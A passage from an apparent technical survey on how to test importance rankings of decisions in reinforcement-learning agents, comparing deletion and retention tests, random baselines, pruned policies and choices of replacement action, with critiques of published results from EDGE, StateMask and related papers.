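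Because $|d|$ is an absolute value, it doesn't show whether the random actions hurt the agent or helped it. If a tennis-playing agent loses a point because it always moves the wrong way, random movement might save the point. $|d|$ would then be as high as if random movement had lost a point the agent was about to win. The outcome depends on the policy's choice in both cases, but only the first is a reason to fix the policy.

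The absolute value can also make luck look like an effect. Suppose the robot's slippery floor behaves differently in every new run, and the experimenter replaces the harmless action at step 2. In 9% of cases the robot succeeded in the recording but falls in the new run, and in another 9% the reverse happens. The average of $d$ is zero, as it should be, but the average of $|d|$ is 0.18. Averaging $d$ before taking the absolute value would fix this, but rescued episodes would then cancel ruined ones. It is more informative to report the two kinds separately and compare them with new runs in which the policy keeps control.

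The formula also breaks down when overriding the policy does not change the result. In that case $d$ is zero, and the score contains the logarithm of zero, which is undefined and tends to minus infinity. This happens often. In six of the ten games used to test StateMask, the final reward has only two possible values, one for winning and one for losing, so $|d|/d_{\max}$ is 1 if overriding the policy reverses the result and 0 if it does not. Cheng and colleagues say they average the score over 500 episodes, but a single unchanged result would make the average minus infinity if they applied the formula literally. The published definitions of the score do not cover this case.

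The choice can determine which method scores higher. For example, in a win-or-lose game with 100 steps, random actions might reverse the result in 60% of episodes when taken during ranking A's run of 10 steps, and in 30% when taken during ranking B's run of 2 steps.

| Treatment of episodes with no change | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Average $\lvert d\rvert$ over all episodes, then take the logarithm | 1.79 | 2.71 |
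| Replace zero with 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Replace zero with 0.000001 | −3.22 | −5.76 |
| Leave those episodes out | 2.30 | 3.91 |

Programmers often add a tiny number to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and here its size determines whether A or B gets the better score. Leaving out the unchanged episodes is worse, because the score then depends only on the length of the run. A ranking that changed one result in 500 would score the same as one with an equally long run that changed them all. Averaging $|d|$ first is the most sensible of the four, though it still has the problem with luck. Anyone comparing published scores should first check which treatment the code used.

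### How EDGE and StateMask scored

Guo and colleagues tested EDGE on Pong, You-Shall-Not-Pass and a simulated penalty shootout called Kick-And-Defend. They compared it with four other ways of finding the steps that best predict the final reward, and EDGE had the best fidelity score in every game for every $K$. The version they tested produced one ranking of step numbers for all episodes of a game. A variant that tailored the ranking to each episode did slightly worse.

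*EDGE* also reports that ranking steps by the agent's own estimate of $V$ worked poorly. Its supplement suggests two reasons. Training leaves errors in the estimate, and even a perfect estimate would give the return expected from a state rather than that state's contribution to the result. Ranking the robot's step 10 first confuses the two in the same way.

Cheng and colleagues ran a much broader comparison for StateMask, using ten games that ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to the strategy game StarCraft II. They compared StateMask with EDGE and two value-based scores. One score ranks states by $V$, and the other ranks them by the lazy gap, the difference between the best action's $Q$ and the average. For each game, they explained 500 episodes with each method, set $K$ to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the steps, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

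StateMask had the highest fidelity score in every game and at every $K$. Its lead over EDGE was particularly clear in StarCraft II and the card game DouDizhu, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to EDGE's difficulty with long episodes. They think the value-based scores did badly in those two games because a value function tends to give neighbouring states similar values, so no step stands out. StateMask also came first in a test on weaker agents in four games. In three of those games, the agents used policies from halfway through training.

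StateMask's wins everywhere are impressive, but its rivals were not as strong as they might have been. Cheng and colleagues cite the critical-states paper by Huang and colleagues as a source for ranking by $V$, but that paper proposed using the gap between the best and the average $Q$. The lazy gap is closer to that proposal, but the agents in at least four of the games had no $Q$ function, so Cheng and colleagues had to approximate one. StateMask also had an advantage over all three rivals because it learns its ranking by making the agent act randomly, as the test does.

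It is also unclear which steps they overrode. The supplement describes overriding the longest unbroken run among the top $K$ steps, as in EDGE. The main text describes overriding a stretch that contains as many critical steps as possible and whose length the experimenter can set in advance. The second procedure could override the same number of steps for every method, so the length adjustment would no longer affect the comparison.

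The most serious omission is a random ranking to compare with the four that were tested. The results show that StateMask did better than the other methods, but not how much of the damage would have happened if the experimenters had picked the steps at random.

### Comparing with random states

Acting randomly usually hurts performance wherever it happens, so part of any drop has nothing to do with the ranking. To measure this part in Pong, Liu and colleagues disturbed the agent's action at the 30 states that the Deep State Identifier ranked highest, whether or not those states were consecutive, and recorded the change in the agent's win rate. They then did the same at 30 randomly chosen states.

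| States where the agent's action was disturbed | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rudder's top 30 | −19.9 |
| Attention network's top 30 | −25.3 |
| Rationale Net's top 30 | −29.2 |
| Saliency method's top 30 | −30.3 |
| 30 random states | −54.9 |
| EDGE's top 30 | −65.5 |
| Deep State Identifier's top 30, trained on one policy | −77.7 |
| Deep State Identifier's top 30, trained on several policies | −85.9 |

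The paper prints the figure for random states without a minus sign, but this is almost certainly a misprint, since all the other changes are negative.

Liu and colleagues compare their method with EDGE in one table and with random states in another. Together, the tables show that overriding the policy at random states caused a drop 71% as large as the one the single-policy version of the Deep State Identifier achieved. This was also a larger drop than four established methods achieved with their top choices, which would mean that those methods were worse than guessing. The comparison is only rough, because Liu and colleagues took the figures for EDGE and the four methods from the EDGE paper and did not repeat the experiments on their own agent. The EDGE experimenters forced random actions at step numbers that were important across many winning episodes.

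A second experiment by Liu and colleagues does not have this problem. They tested the Deep State Identifier on Pong policies it had not seen in training, which differed in random seed, length of training or network architecture. With the version trained on one policy, overriding the new policies at the highlighted states lowered their win rates by 31 to 40 points, but overriding them at random states lowered the rates by 50 to 63 points. The ranking was worse than random in all three cases, by 10 to 33 points. It may have concentrated on moments when the new policies had little to do, while the random states were spread over the whole game and included some that mattered.

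The version trained on several policies did far better, lowering the win rates of unseen policies by 77 to 85 points. Liu and colleagues see this as a strength, and for some purposes it is, but a ranking that works almost equally well on unseen policies probably reflects what matters in Pong generally. A similar ranking for the building would list steps 4 and 8, because every robot depends on them. It would pass a deletion test even on the robot that can't handle the right-hand corridor, but it would omit step 2, the only decision that sets that robot apart.

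Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, ran the random comparison in six environments. Part of their method for attacking trained agents selects between 20 and 40 states where a random action by the victim would do the most harm. They measured how often the victim failed when it followed its own policy, when it acted randomly in the selected states, and when it acted randomly in the same number of randomly chosen states.

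| Environment | Failure rate with no override | Rise with random states overridden (points) | Rise with selected states overridden (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick-And-Defend | 48% | +3 | +35 |
| Leaving a highway | 39% | +6 | +31 |
| Merging onto a highway | 43% | +4 | +29 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 52% | +5 | +27 |
| Another car cutting in | 41% | +5 | +27 |
| Sumo-Human | 65% | +3 | +23 |

In Sumo-Human, two humanoid robots try to push each other out of a ring. The victim failed in 65% of its matches when left alone, in 68% when random actions replaced its own at randomly chosen states, and in 88% when they replaced its own at the selected states. Across the six environments, overriding random states raised the failure rate by 3 to 6 percentage points, and overriding the selected states raised it by 23 to 35. Most of the increase at the selected states was therefore due to which states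 were overridden.

This is much better evidence than a drop with no comparison, but Jiang and colleagues trained their selector to lower the victim's return with random actions, then tested it by measuring how much random actions lowered the victim's performance. The result confirms that the training worked, but it is weaker evidence that other kinds of mistakes in those states would also make the victim do badly. They also don't report how many episodes they ran or how much the results varied. The rise from 65% to 68% in Sumo-Human could easily be chance. The difference between 68% and 88% is harder to attribute to chance, because even with only 100 episodes per condition it would be about 3.5 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

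Overriding the policy at random states did enormous damage in Pong and very little in Sumo-Human. One likely reason is that a single missed ball costs the agent a point in Pong, while a wrestler can often recover from a clumsy movement. There is no standard correction for the harm of acting randomly, so researchers have to measure it for each game and agent. They still need this measurement when they use the EDGE score. The Pong episodes lasted 200 steps, so the 30 random states made up 15% of each. Applying the formula to these states gives a score of $\ln(0.549/0.15) \approx 1.3$, which looks fairly good even though the ranking contains no information.

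### Reading a positive or a null result

If overriding the highlighted run does clearly more damage than overriding a random selection of the same size, the outcome depends on what the policy does somewhere in that run. The result doesn't show which steps in the run matter. The robot's success rate falls to 45% when it acts randomly from step 3 to step 5, but the experimenter would have to override the steps one at a time to find out whether steps 3 and 5 are harmless. A positive result also doesn't rule out equally important decisions elsewhere. A ranking that contained only step 8 would pass, with a drop from 90% to 60%, even though it would leave out the stairwell.

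A positive result also provides little evidence of why the policy chose as it did. The robot might avoid the stairwell because its camera detects the stairs, or because it has memorised a route. Random actions at step 4 would be equally damaging in both cases.

A null result is harder to interpret. If a ranking has steps 4, 9 and 10 at the top, the EDGE test overrides only steps 9 and 10, and the robot still succeeds 90% of the time. The ranking fails the test even though it includes the robot's most important decision, step 4. A random action can also match the policy's choice, which happens half the time at step 4 because the robot has only two actions there. An experimenter who ran the episode once could easily conclude that the step didn't matter, but the chance of picking the safe action in all of five runs is about 3%.

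In other cases, the effect exists but cannot show up in the reward. If a game records only wins and losses, overriding an agent that was going to lose anyway cannot lower its reward, and the Sumo-Human victim was already losing 65% of its matches. Cheng and colleagues also list as a limitation of StateMask that helpful and harmful decisions in the same episode may cancel out. If random actions replace one good decision and one bad one, the final reward may stay the same even though both decisions mattered.

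The policy also gets control back after the override, and it may correct the error. If the robot takes a wrong turn at step 6 and the policy steers it back at step 7, the delivery still succeeds. This shows that the outcome doesn't depend on step 6 as long as the policy is in charge afterwards, but not that the robot could do without the policy at both steps.

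## Does the policy still work if only its highlighted decisions are kept?

A deletion test shows whether the highlighted decisions are needed, but it lets the policy repair the damage once it regains control. A *retention test* prevents this by letting the policy choose the action only at the highlighted states and using a replacement action everywhere else. The experimenter then measures how much performance remains to see whether the highlighted decisions are enough.

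### Needed or enough

Suppose the delivery robot follows its policy at a few chosen steps and acts randomly at all the others. Its success rate then depends on which steps those are:

| Steps where the policy keeps control | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All ten | 90% |
| 4 and 8 | 90% |
| Only 4 | 60% |
| Only 8 | 45% |
| None | 30% |

A ranking that highlights only step 8 passes a deletion test but does badly on a retention test. When only step 8 is kept, half the runs end in the stairwell, so something important must be missing from the ranking.

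Retention tests don't detect unnecessary steps in a list. A list of all ten steps passes, and a list of steps 4, 8, 9 and 10 does as well as one with only steps 4 and 8. Researchers therefore start with no decisions kept, restore them in order of rank, and record how quickly performance recovers. The robot returns to 90% after two steps are restored if the ranking begins with steps 4 and 8, but stays at or below 45% until the last step is restored if the ranking puts step 4 last.

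The bottom row of the table matters too. A success rate of 45% sounds like half the original performance, but the robot manages 30% with no policy at all. A fairer measure sets that result to 0 and the full policy's result to 1:

$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{P_{\text{kept}} - P_{\text{none}}}{P_{\text{full}} - P_{\text{none}}}$$

By this measure, keeping only step 4 recovers 50% of what the policy contributes, and keeping only step 8 recovers 25%.

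### From mutant runs to a ranking

*Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2021) combines a retention test with a ranking method borrowed from software debugging. Programmers use this method, spectrum-based fault localisation, to find the line of code that causes a bug. They run the program on many tests and record which lines each test executes. A line is suspicious if it runs more often in tests that fail than in tests that pass. Pouget and colleagues treat each episode as a test and look for states where replacing the policy's action correlates with failure.

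The user first chooses a default action to replace the policy's own and a mark that an episode has to reach to count as a pass. In the main experiments, the default was to repeat the previous action. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, an episode passed if the agent lasted all 200 steps. The method then works as follows:

1. Start an episode. Whenever the agent reaches a new state, toss a weighted coin to decide whether to "mutate" that state.
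2. Take the default action in mutated states and the policy's action in the others. If the agent returns to a state during the same episode, the earlier toss still applies.
3. Record whether the episode passed or failed.
4. Repeat with new coin tosses, 5,000 times in the case of CartPole.
5. For each state, sort the episodes that visited it into four counts: default action and failed, default action and passed, policy's action and failed, policy's action and passed.
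6. Turn the four counts into a score and rank the states by it.

Pouget and colleagues randomly mutated 40% of new states in CartPole and 20% in the other environments. If too many states are mutated, nearly every episode fails and the counts can't be used to tell states apart. If too few are mutated, many states are never tested. They also adjusted the pass mark to get a reasonable mixture of passes and failures.

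Atari games pose another problem because the exact same screen rarely appears twice. Pouget and colleagues shrank each screen to 18 by 14 pixels with a few shades of grey, then treated screens that looked identical as one state.

Suppose the robot makes 160 mutant runs with a fair coin and random default actions, and every outcome occurs exactly as often as expected. The coin mutates step 4 in 80 runs, and 40 of those end in the stairwell. These 40 runs count towards step 4 but not towards steps 6 and 8, which they never reach.

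| | Default, failed | Default, passed | Policy, failed | Policy, passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 0.68 |
| Step 8 | 24 | 36 | 6 | 54 | 0.67 |
| Step 6 | 15 | 45 | 15 | 45 | 0.50 |

The scores come from a formula called Tarantula, one of four that Pouget and colleagues used. Let $f$ be the share of failed runs in which the default action replaced the policy's, and $p$ the same share among passed runs. The score is

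$$\frac{f}{f + p}$$

At step 4, $f$ is 50/70, or 0.71, and $p$ is 30/90, or 0.33, so the score is 0.68. At step 6, the default action is equally common in failed and passed runs, so the score is a neutral 0.5. The ranking correctly puts steps 4 and 8 first.

This example puts the default action in the place of the executed line of code, whereas the paper's notation puts the policy's own action there. Taken literally, the paper's formulas would give the most decisive states the lowest scores. The published rankings put decisive states near the top, so this is probably an error in the notation.

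Other formulas can give a different order. Wong-II takes the runs that used the default action at a step and subtracts the number that passed from the number that failed, which gives 50 − 30 = 20 for step 4 and 24 − 36 = −12 for step 8. All 160 runs reach the harmless step 2, where the result is 35 − 45 = −10. Wong-II ranks step 2 above step 8 because step 2 comes before the stairwell, so its score includes failures that happen there. No formula is best for every program, so Pouget and colleagues used all four and combined the results.

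### How much of the policy could go

Pouget and colleagues evaluated a ranking by building *pruned policies*, which follow the original policy in the top-ranked states and take the default action everywhere else. Without retraining the agent, they restored the original policy in more and more states until the pruned policy recovered 90% of the original's performance. They then measured the share of recorded states they had restored and the share of steps in an episode that used the original policy.

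In CartPole, the pruned policy recovered 90% of the original policy's performance by keeping the original decisions in 31% of the states, which accounted for 22% of the steps. With a random ranking, it needed 65% of the states and 69% of the steps. This is strong evidence for the ranking, since the pruned policy repeated its previous action on nearly four in five steps and still balanced the pole almost as well as the original.

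The paper stresses that the default action can often replace the policy in 90% of states. This was true in Breakout, but the agent spent 54% of its steps in the other 10%, so the policy still made more than half of the decisions.

In several Atari games, including Alien, Bank Heist, Boxing, Chopper Command and Road Runner, the pruned policy never recovered 90% of the original performance. In Boxing, it recovered only 30%. About 75% of the states it visited in Boxing had never appeared in the mutant runs, so they had no rank, and the agent took the default action in them even when every ranked state was restored. This failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the ranked states were the right ones. Pouget and colleagues suggest collecting more mutant runs, simplifying the states further, or letting the policy act in any state without a rank.

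The two ways of measuring can lead to opposite conclusions about the same ranking. The table below shows what was needed to recover half of the original performance in six of the environments.

| | Ranking: states | Ranking: steps | Random order: states | Random order: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 6% | 13% | 46% | 47% |
| Krull | 19% | 20% | 64% | 57% |
| Pong | 10% | 33% | 50% | 42% |
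| Seaquest | 30% | 55% | 70% | 56% |
| Battle Zone | 30% | 76% | 52% | 42% |
| Demon Attack | 20% | 95% | 90% | 84% |

The ranking from Pouget and colleagues' method and a random ranking both recovered half the original policy's performance in 23 environments. The method's ranking needed fewer states to do this in all 23, but fewer steps in only 16. It needed the same number of steps in two and more in five. In Demon Attack, its top 20% of states covered 95% of the agent's steps, so the pruned policy was almost the same as the original.

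Even these figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. At each point on the curve, Pouget and colleagues reported whichever of the four formulas did best, so their method had four chances to beat the random order. They also reported the best performance achieved with a given share of states *or fewer*, so the published curves can't show when restoring a state makes a pruned policy worse. This sometimes happens because the restored decision can lead the agent into a situation where it needs other decisions that are still missing. Both choices make sense for someone who wants a simple policy that works and can pick the best one, but less so for judging whether a particular ranking is right.

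For the Atari games, Pouget and colleagues set 0% on the performance scale at the score of an agent that acts randomly. The correction is large in Atlantis, where random play earns 7,950 points and the trained policy 14,170. Without it, random play would score 56%. But a fully pruned policy in the main experiments repeats its previous action instead of acting randomly, so it may score above or below 0%.

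### Why common states look important

A ranking that puts the most frequently visited states first can look excellent in a retention test. Suppose mutant runs have taken the robot all over the building and recorded 100 states. Ten are on its usual route, and it rarely enters the other 90. With the policy restored in only the ten most visited states, or 10% of the total, the robot succeeds 90% of the time. But those ten states make up its entire normal run, so the policy still makes every decision, and the ranking hasn't distinguished the stairwell from the empty corridor. A ranking with steps 4 and 8 at the top achieves the same success rate with the policy restored in only 2% of the states and 20% of the steps.

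Pouget and colleagues found this pattern when they used visit frequency as a baseline. Restoring the most frequently visited states first recovered performance quickly, because the agent soon stopped taking default actions at all. Most of this advantage disappeared when they counted steps instead of restored states.

A mathematical result helps explain why visit counts preserve performance so well. *Representation of Reinforcement Learning Policies in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2020) considers a policy that acts randomly in rarely visited states, and uses a theorem by Simão and colleagues to bound how much return it can lose. With high probability, the loss is below a limit that shrinks as the number of recorded runs grows. However bad the actions in these states are, they rarely hurt the agent because it rarely enters them.

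That makes visit counts useful for shrinking a policy. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes the least-visited nodes from decision-tree policies. After each round, it checks that the reward hasn't fallen by more than a set amount and is still above a fixed minimum. The smaller tree performs nearly as well, but it could easily lack the node for the robot's rarely used side corridor, where a wrong turn is fatal.

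In CartPole, the pole is upright most of the time, but the method of Pouget and colleagues ranks the less common states where it is about to fall as more important. They compared their good policy, which earned a reward of 200, with a poor one that earned 97. The two chose the same action in about 64% of all states, but in about 80% of the top-ranked tenth. In the most visited tenth, they disagreed more often than they did overall. Pouget and colleagues conclude that the poor policy had already learned to handle the important states and fell short in the fine-tuning. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with the idea that the top-ranked decisions determine performance, since the poor policy matched the good one on most of those decisions and still earned less than half the reward.

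Frequently visited states are sometimes important, however. In *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, Levin and Chockler (2023) compared ranking states by visit frequency with methods that rank groups of states. In the game Bowling, visit frequency did well even when they counted steps rather than states. Their best method reached 80% of the original reward slightly sooner, but visit frequency was first to reach 95%. In Krull, visit frequency kept pace with two of their three methods when they counted states, but did poorly when they counted steps. A ranking that does well on states but badly on steps probably reflects where the agent spends its time, while one that does well on both may reflect more than that.

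The share of states is also hard to compare across experiments because it depends on what counts as a state. When Pouget and colleagues described each Breakout screen by only the positions of the ball and paddle, recovering half the performance took 40% of the states instead of 10%, but 41% of the steps instead of 54%. The policy had to make fewer decisions even though the share of states rose. The share of steps can be compared because it means the same thing under both descriptions.

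### Training a network to find what can go

StateMask builds the retention test into its training. Cheng and colleagues leave the agent's policy unchanged and train a second network, the mask, which takes each state as input and selects either the policy's action or a random one. A state's importance is the probability that the mask keeps the policy's action there.

The goal is to keep the expected return of the masked agent, $\eta(\pi)$, as close as possible to that of the original agent, $\eta(\bar\pi)$:

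$$\min\; |\eta(\pi) - \eta(\bar\pi)|$$

A mask that never substituted a random action would leave the return unchanged, but it would not show which steps matter. The full formulation therefore requires a minimum share of random actions. In practice, training replaces this requirement with a bonus for randomising more steps, and a setting called $w$ controls the size of the bonus. With a suitable bonus, the mask should learn to randomise as many steps as it can without changing the return.

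The absolute value makes training awkward, because raising the masked agent's return when it is too low and lowering it when it is too high can overshoot back and forth without settling. Cheng and colleagues therefore limit how far each update may go. If the original agent's return is 10 and the masked agent's is 6, an update may raise the masked agent's return to at most 14. Any value between 6 and 14 is at least as close to 10 as 6 is, so the error shouldn't grow. The actual updates rely on estimates, but the error did fall steadily during training in all ten games.

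After training, Cheng and colleagues ran 500 episodes with the mask and 500 without it, and calculated the difference in average return as a percentage of the original.

| Game | Relative error | Bonus for randomising ($w$) |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.00% | 0 |
| StarCraft II | 0.40% | 0 |
| Pong | 0.89% | 0.0001 |
| Connect 4 | 2.09% | 0.001 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 2.58% | 0 |
| Pendulum | 5.56% | 0 |
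| Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.43% | 0.00001 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 7.78% | 0 |
| Breakthrough | 11.02% | 0.001 |
| DouDizhu | 14.98% | 0.001 |

The mean error was 5.17% and the largest was 14.98%, so the masked agents performed much like the originals. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the mask accurately finds the least important steps.

That conclusion also requires knowing the share of steps that the mask randomised in each game, which isn't reported alongside the errors. A mask that randomised every step except the robot's steps 4 and 8 would be ideal and have an error of 0%, but a nearly useless mask that randomised only step 10 would have the same error. In five of the ten games, including CartPole, where the result was perfect, the bonus was zero, so nothing in the training objective encouraged the mask to randomise more steps once the returns matched. Cheng and colleagues varied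 the bonus in Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass and found that it could increase the share of randomised steps.

StateMask also does not compare its mask with one that randomises the same number of steps, chosen at random. In a game where most actions hardly matter, such a mask might do about as well. Because StateMask's mask was trained to preserve the return, a preserved return mainly shows that the training worked. StateMask's results in deletion tests are better evidence that its ranking contains useful information.

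### Correlation, causation and coin tosses

Fault localisation measures correlation, because it looks for default actions that tend to occur in failed runs. McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, tried to measure the effect of each decision directly. Their score compares the expected return from the start of the episode when the agent takes its chosen action $a_t$ at step $t$ with the average when it takes a random action $a'_t$ there instead:

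$$C(s_t,a_t) = V_{\pi,a_t}(s_0) - \mathbb{E}_{a'_t \sim \pi_{\text{rand}}}\left[V_{\pi,a'_t}(s_0)\right]$$

The policy makes all the other decisions in both cases. For the robot, the score equals the gap between the best and the average $Q$, which is 0.45 at step 4 and 0.3 at step 8. McNamee and Chockler instead estimate the effect from sampled runs, so they don't have to trust the agent's own value network.

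McNamee and Chockler tested the causal score on 20 small grid worlds where the agent had to reach a goal without falling into lava. They used it to build pruned policies, which took random actions in low-ranked states, and compared these with policies pruned using the fault-localisation ranking. Both sets of policies performed about equally well. McNamee and Chockler call the results preliminary and acknowledge that the causal ranking brought no overall improvement, but argue that it is more direct and easier to interpret.

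The tie is less surprising than the labels suggest. In the mutant runs, a coin toss decides whether the agent takes the default action, so the situation can't influence that choice. This makes the runs a randomised experiment, like a drug trial, so the link between taking the default action at a given state and failing reflects a real effect.

The causal score and the mutant runs differ in how the agent behaves at the other steps. In the 160 mutant runs of the robot, a random action at step 4 raises the failure rate from 20 in 80 to 50 in 80, an increase of 37.5 percentage points, compared with 45 points for the causal score. The effect is smaller in the mutant runs because some robots that survive step 4 go on to fail at step 8, where the coin has also put a random action. The causal score therefore measures how much a decision matters to the policy as it normally runs, rather than to an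 agent that keeps making mistakes, as in the mutant runs. This makes the causal score the more natural match for a deletion test of single steps. In a retention test the agent acts randomly most of the time, which is closer to the mutant runs.

### Later uses of pruned policies

In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) keep the policy's decisions in the top-ranked states and assume that the agent takes the worst possible action everywhere else. If the agent is still safe, the full policy must be safe too, whatever it does in the unexamined states. An average over random actions can't show that a pruned policy is safe, because the worst action might never have been sampled.

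Under this assumption, the robot still succeeds 90% of the time if it keeps the policy's actions at steps 4 and 8, because no action at the other steps does harm. If it keeps only the action at step 4, it never succeeds, because the worst action at step 8 always ends the delivery. Keeping only step 4 gives a 60% success rate when the other actions are random.

Pranger and colleagues also calculate an optimistic estimate, which assumes the agent takes the safest possible action in every unexamined state. A state counts as safe if the pessimistic estimate meets the safety requirement and unsafe if the optimistic one falls short. The remaining states need more testing. The method looks up the policy's action in the states where the choice could affect safety most, fixes those actions, and recalculates both estimates. It repeats this until the estimates are close enough.

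In a grid world with lava, Pranger and colleagues had to check the policy only 33 times to classify all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. When they examined states in random order instead, they had to check almost all of them. Checking the states that mattered most for safety was therefore enough to classify the whole grid, which is a much stronger result than a good average score.

The guarantee requires an accurate model of the environment, including the probability of every outcome, and a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. It also takes a lot of testing in large environments. For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group, so unsafe behaviour in the untested states could go unnoticed. The first ranking is based only on the environment, so it shows where a bad decision would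 be dangerous for any agent. The later rounds then take account of what this agent does.

Other researchers have trained agents from the start to make few decisions. In *Timing is Everything* (2022), every action carries a penalty, and the agent first decides whether to act. In *TempoRL* (2021), the agent chooses an action and how long to repeat it, so the states where it makes these choices form a list of key states, though some are included only because the agent reached the longest repetition allowed. These agents were trained with long stretches of inaction or repetition, whereas a pruned policy first encounters them in the test. But their key states describe the newly trained agent, and an existing policy for the same task may depend on different ones.

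## What should replace the policy's choice, and what should be measured?

Most of the tests so far replaced the policy's actions with random ones and measured the reward. Both the replacement and the measure affect the result, because a decision matters only compared with what the agent would have done instead, and only for a particular outcome. Two careful experimenters could test the same ranking on the same robot and disagree because they chose different replacements or measured different outcomes.

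### One robot, five replacements

Suppose the delivery robot can steer at any angle. At step 4, driving straight on is safe, and the robot would have to turn sharply to reach the stairwell. At step 8, it is following a bend on a ramp with an open edge, and it would go over the edge if it drove straight on or steered a few degrees too wide. The table shows how often the robot delivers the parcel when the experimenter replaces one action and leaves the rest to the policy. As before, the random action is one of the two options at step 4 or one of the three at step 8.

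| Replacement action | Success with step 4 replaced | Success with step 8 replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Random action | 45% | 60% |
| Default action (drive straight on) | 90% | 0% |
| Worst action | 0% | 0% |
| Worst small steering error | 90% | 0% |
| Fresh draw from the policy | 90% | 90% |

Step 4 matters more than step 8 if the replacement is random. Only step 8 matters if the replacement is the default or a small error. The two steps matter equally if the replacement is the worst action, and neither matters if the policy chooses again. All of these results are correct, but a ranking that doesn't specify its replacement could mean any of them.

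### Random actions

A random replacement shows how much the agent gains by using its policy instead of leaving a decision to chance. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the "true criticality" of a moment this way:

$$c(t,n;\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_\gamma] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R_\gamma]$$

$R_\gamma$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards, and $\pi'(t,n)$ is a policy that acts randomly for $n$ steps from $t$ and otherwise follows $\pi$. The difference is the reward the agent can expect to lose.

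They considered using the variance of the reward instead, but it can put states in the wrong order. Suppose the policy's action earns 100 and each of the 20 alternatives earns −100. Any other action then lowers the reward by 200, and the variance over the 21 actions is about 1,814. If the 21 rewards are spread evenly from −100 to 100, a random action lowers the reward by only 100 on average, but the variance doubles to about 3,667.

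The random choice in this definition can match the policy's own action. Excluding that action would lower success to 0% at step 4 and 45% at step 8, instead of 45% and 60%. Including it makes decisions with few options look less important, which could distort a ranking for a card game where the number of legal moves varies.

Averaging can also hide a rare disaster. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a driver who would hit a wall by suddenly turning the wheel, but could safely change speed or turn slightly. If only one in a hundred possible actions hits the wall, averaging over them all makes the moment look safe. The paper suggests weighting each action by how likely the policy is to take it. But in an ordinary weighted variance, an action the policy never takes has zero weight, so a careful driver's score would not reflect the danger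 of hitting the wall.

Random actions also do little harm where the policy is already making a mistake. Grushin and colleagues point out that true criticality is low just before an agent's ship is destroyed in the shooting game Beamrider, because the agent's own actions lead to the loss. An engineer investigating the loss would want to see those moments. Comparing the policy's action with the best possible one would find them, but the experimenter would need a near-optimal policy to identify the best action. Grushin and colleagues had more success with a quick score based on the gap between the agent's best and worst actions. For one of their two Beamrider agents, this score was in its top 5% just before 47% of the agent's deaths.

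### Default actions

A default action is useful when the agent has an obvious thing to do without a policy, such as carrying on as before. The test then shows where the agent needs to do something else. The test can mislead if the default suits some states better than others. In CartPole, pushing the cart right helps when the pole leans right and makes things worse when it leans left. With "push right" as the default, only the left-leaning states would look important, even though the task is symmetrical.

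In their pruning experiments, Pouget and colleagues usually replaced the policy's choice with a repeat of the previous action. They also ran the experiments with random actions instead. They report that the results were similar or slightly worse, differing by 10% or less in most games, and conclude that the choice of replacement did not affect their findings.

Their detailed results are less reassuring. Among the environments they tried with both defaults, pruned policies recovered 90% of the original performance in 15 when the default was to repeat actions, but in only 12 when it was to act randomly. In seven of those 12, switching defaults changed the share of steps that used the original policy by at most 10 percentage points. In the other five, the share changed by 14 to 54 points. With random actions, it rose from 22% to 61% in CartPole and from 42% to 96% in Pong. With a random ranking,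 89% was enough in Pong, so the method had no advantage there. The comparison also doesn't show whether the same states ranked highest with both defaults.

### The worst action

Replacing the policy's choice with the worst one shows how much harm a single mistake could do. This suits a safety check like the one by Pranger and colleagues, but it is less helpful for ranking. A driver could swerve off the road at almost any moment, so almost every moment would look critical.

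The experimenter also has to know which action is worst, and usually relies on the agent's own estimate. Grushin and colleagues rejected this replacement because the action the agent rates lowest may not be bad at all, and the test would then underestimate how critical the state is.

### Small errors, and the SCRIM measure

Random actions can be unrealistic in continuous control, where an action is a set of numbers, such as how far to move a gripper in each direction. On a scale from −1 to 1, a random number differs from the policy's by at least 0.5 on average. A working robot arm rarely makes errors this large, so the damage random actions cause is a poor guide to the damage caused by the arm's usual errors.

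Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, propose a measure called SCRIM for robots trained by imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded demonstrations. A state's criticality is the most harm that a small error could do there:

$$C_\epsilon(s) = \max_{|\delta_j|\le\epsilon} \bar Q(s,\pi_E(s)+\delta) - \bar Q(s,\pi_E(s))$$

$\pi_E(s)$ is the expert's action, and $\delta$ is an error that changes each number in the action by at most $\epsilon$. $\bar Q$ is higher when the robot is more likely to fail, unlike an ordinary $Q$. To estimate the formula's value, Ciftci and colleagues leave the policy unchanged and train an adversary, a second network that adds small errors to the policy's actions to make the robot fail. They train the network that estimates $\bar Q$ at the same time.

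In a task where the robot picks up a hammer and drives in a nail, the score rises just before the grasp, as the gripper lines up with the handle. A slightly misaligned gripper can drop the hammer. The gap between best and average $Q$ misses this phase and peaks when the robot is touching objects.

The scores also depend on the size of error allowed, because no state looks critical if the limit is too small and every state does if it is too large. To choose a limit for a cube-stacking task, Ciftci and colleagues added random errors at every step. The robot succeeded in 72% of attempts with no errors, 24% with errors of up to 0.005, and none with errors of up to 0.02. They chose 0.005 as the limit.

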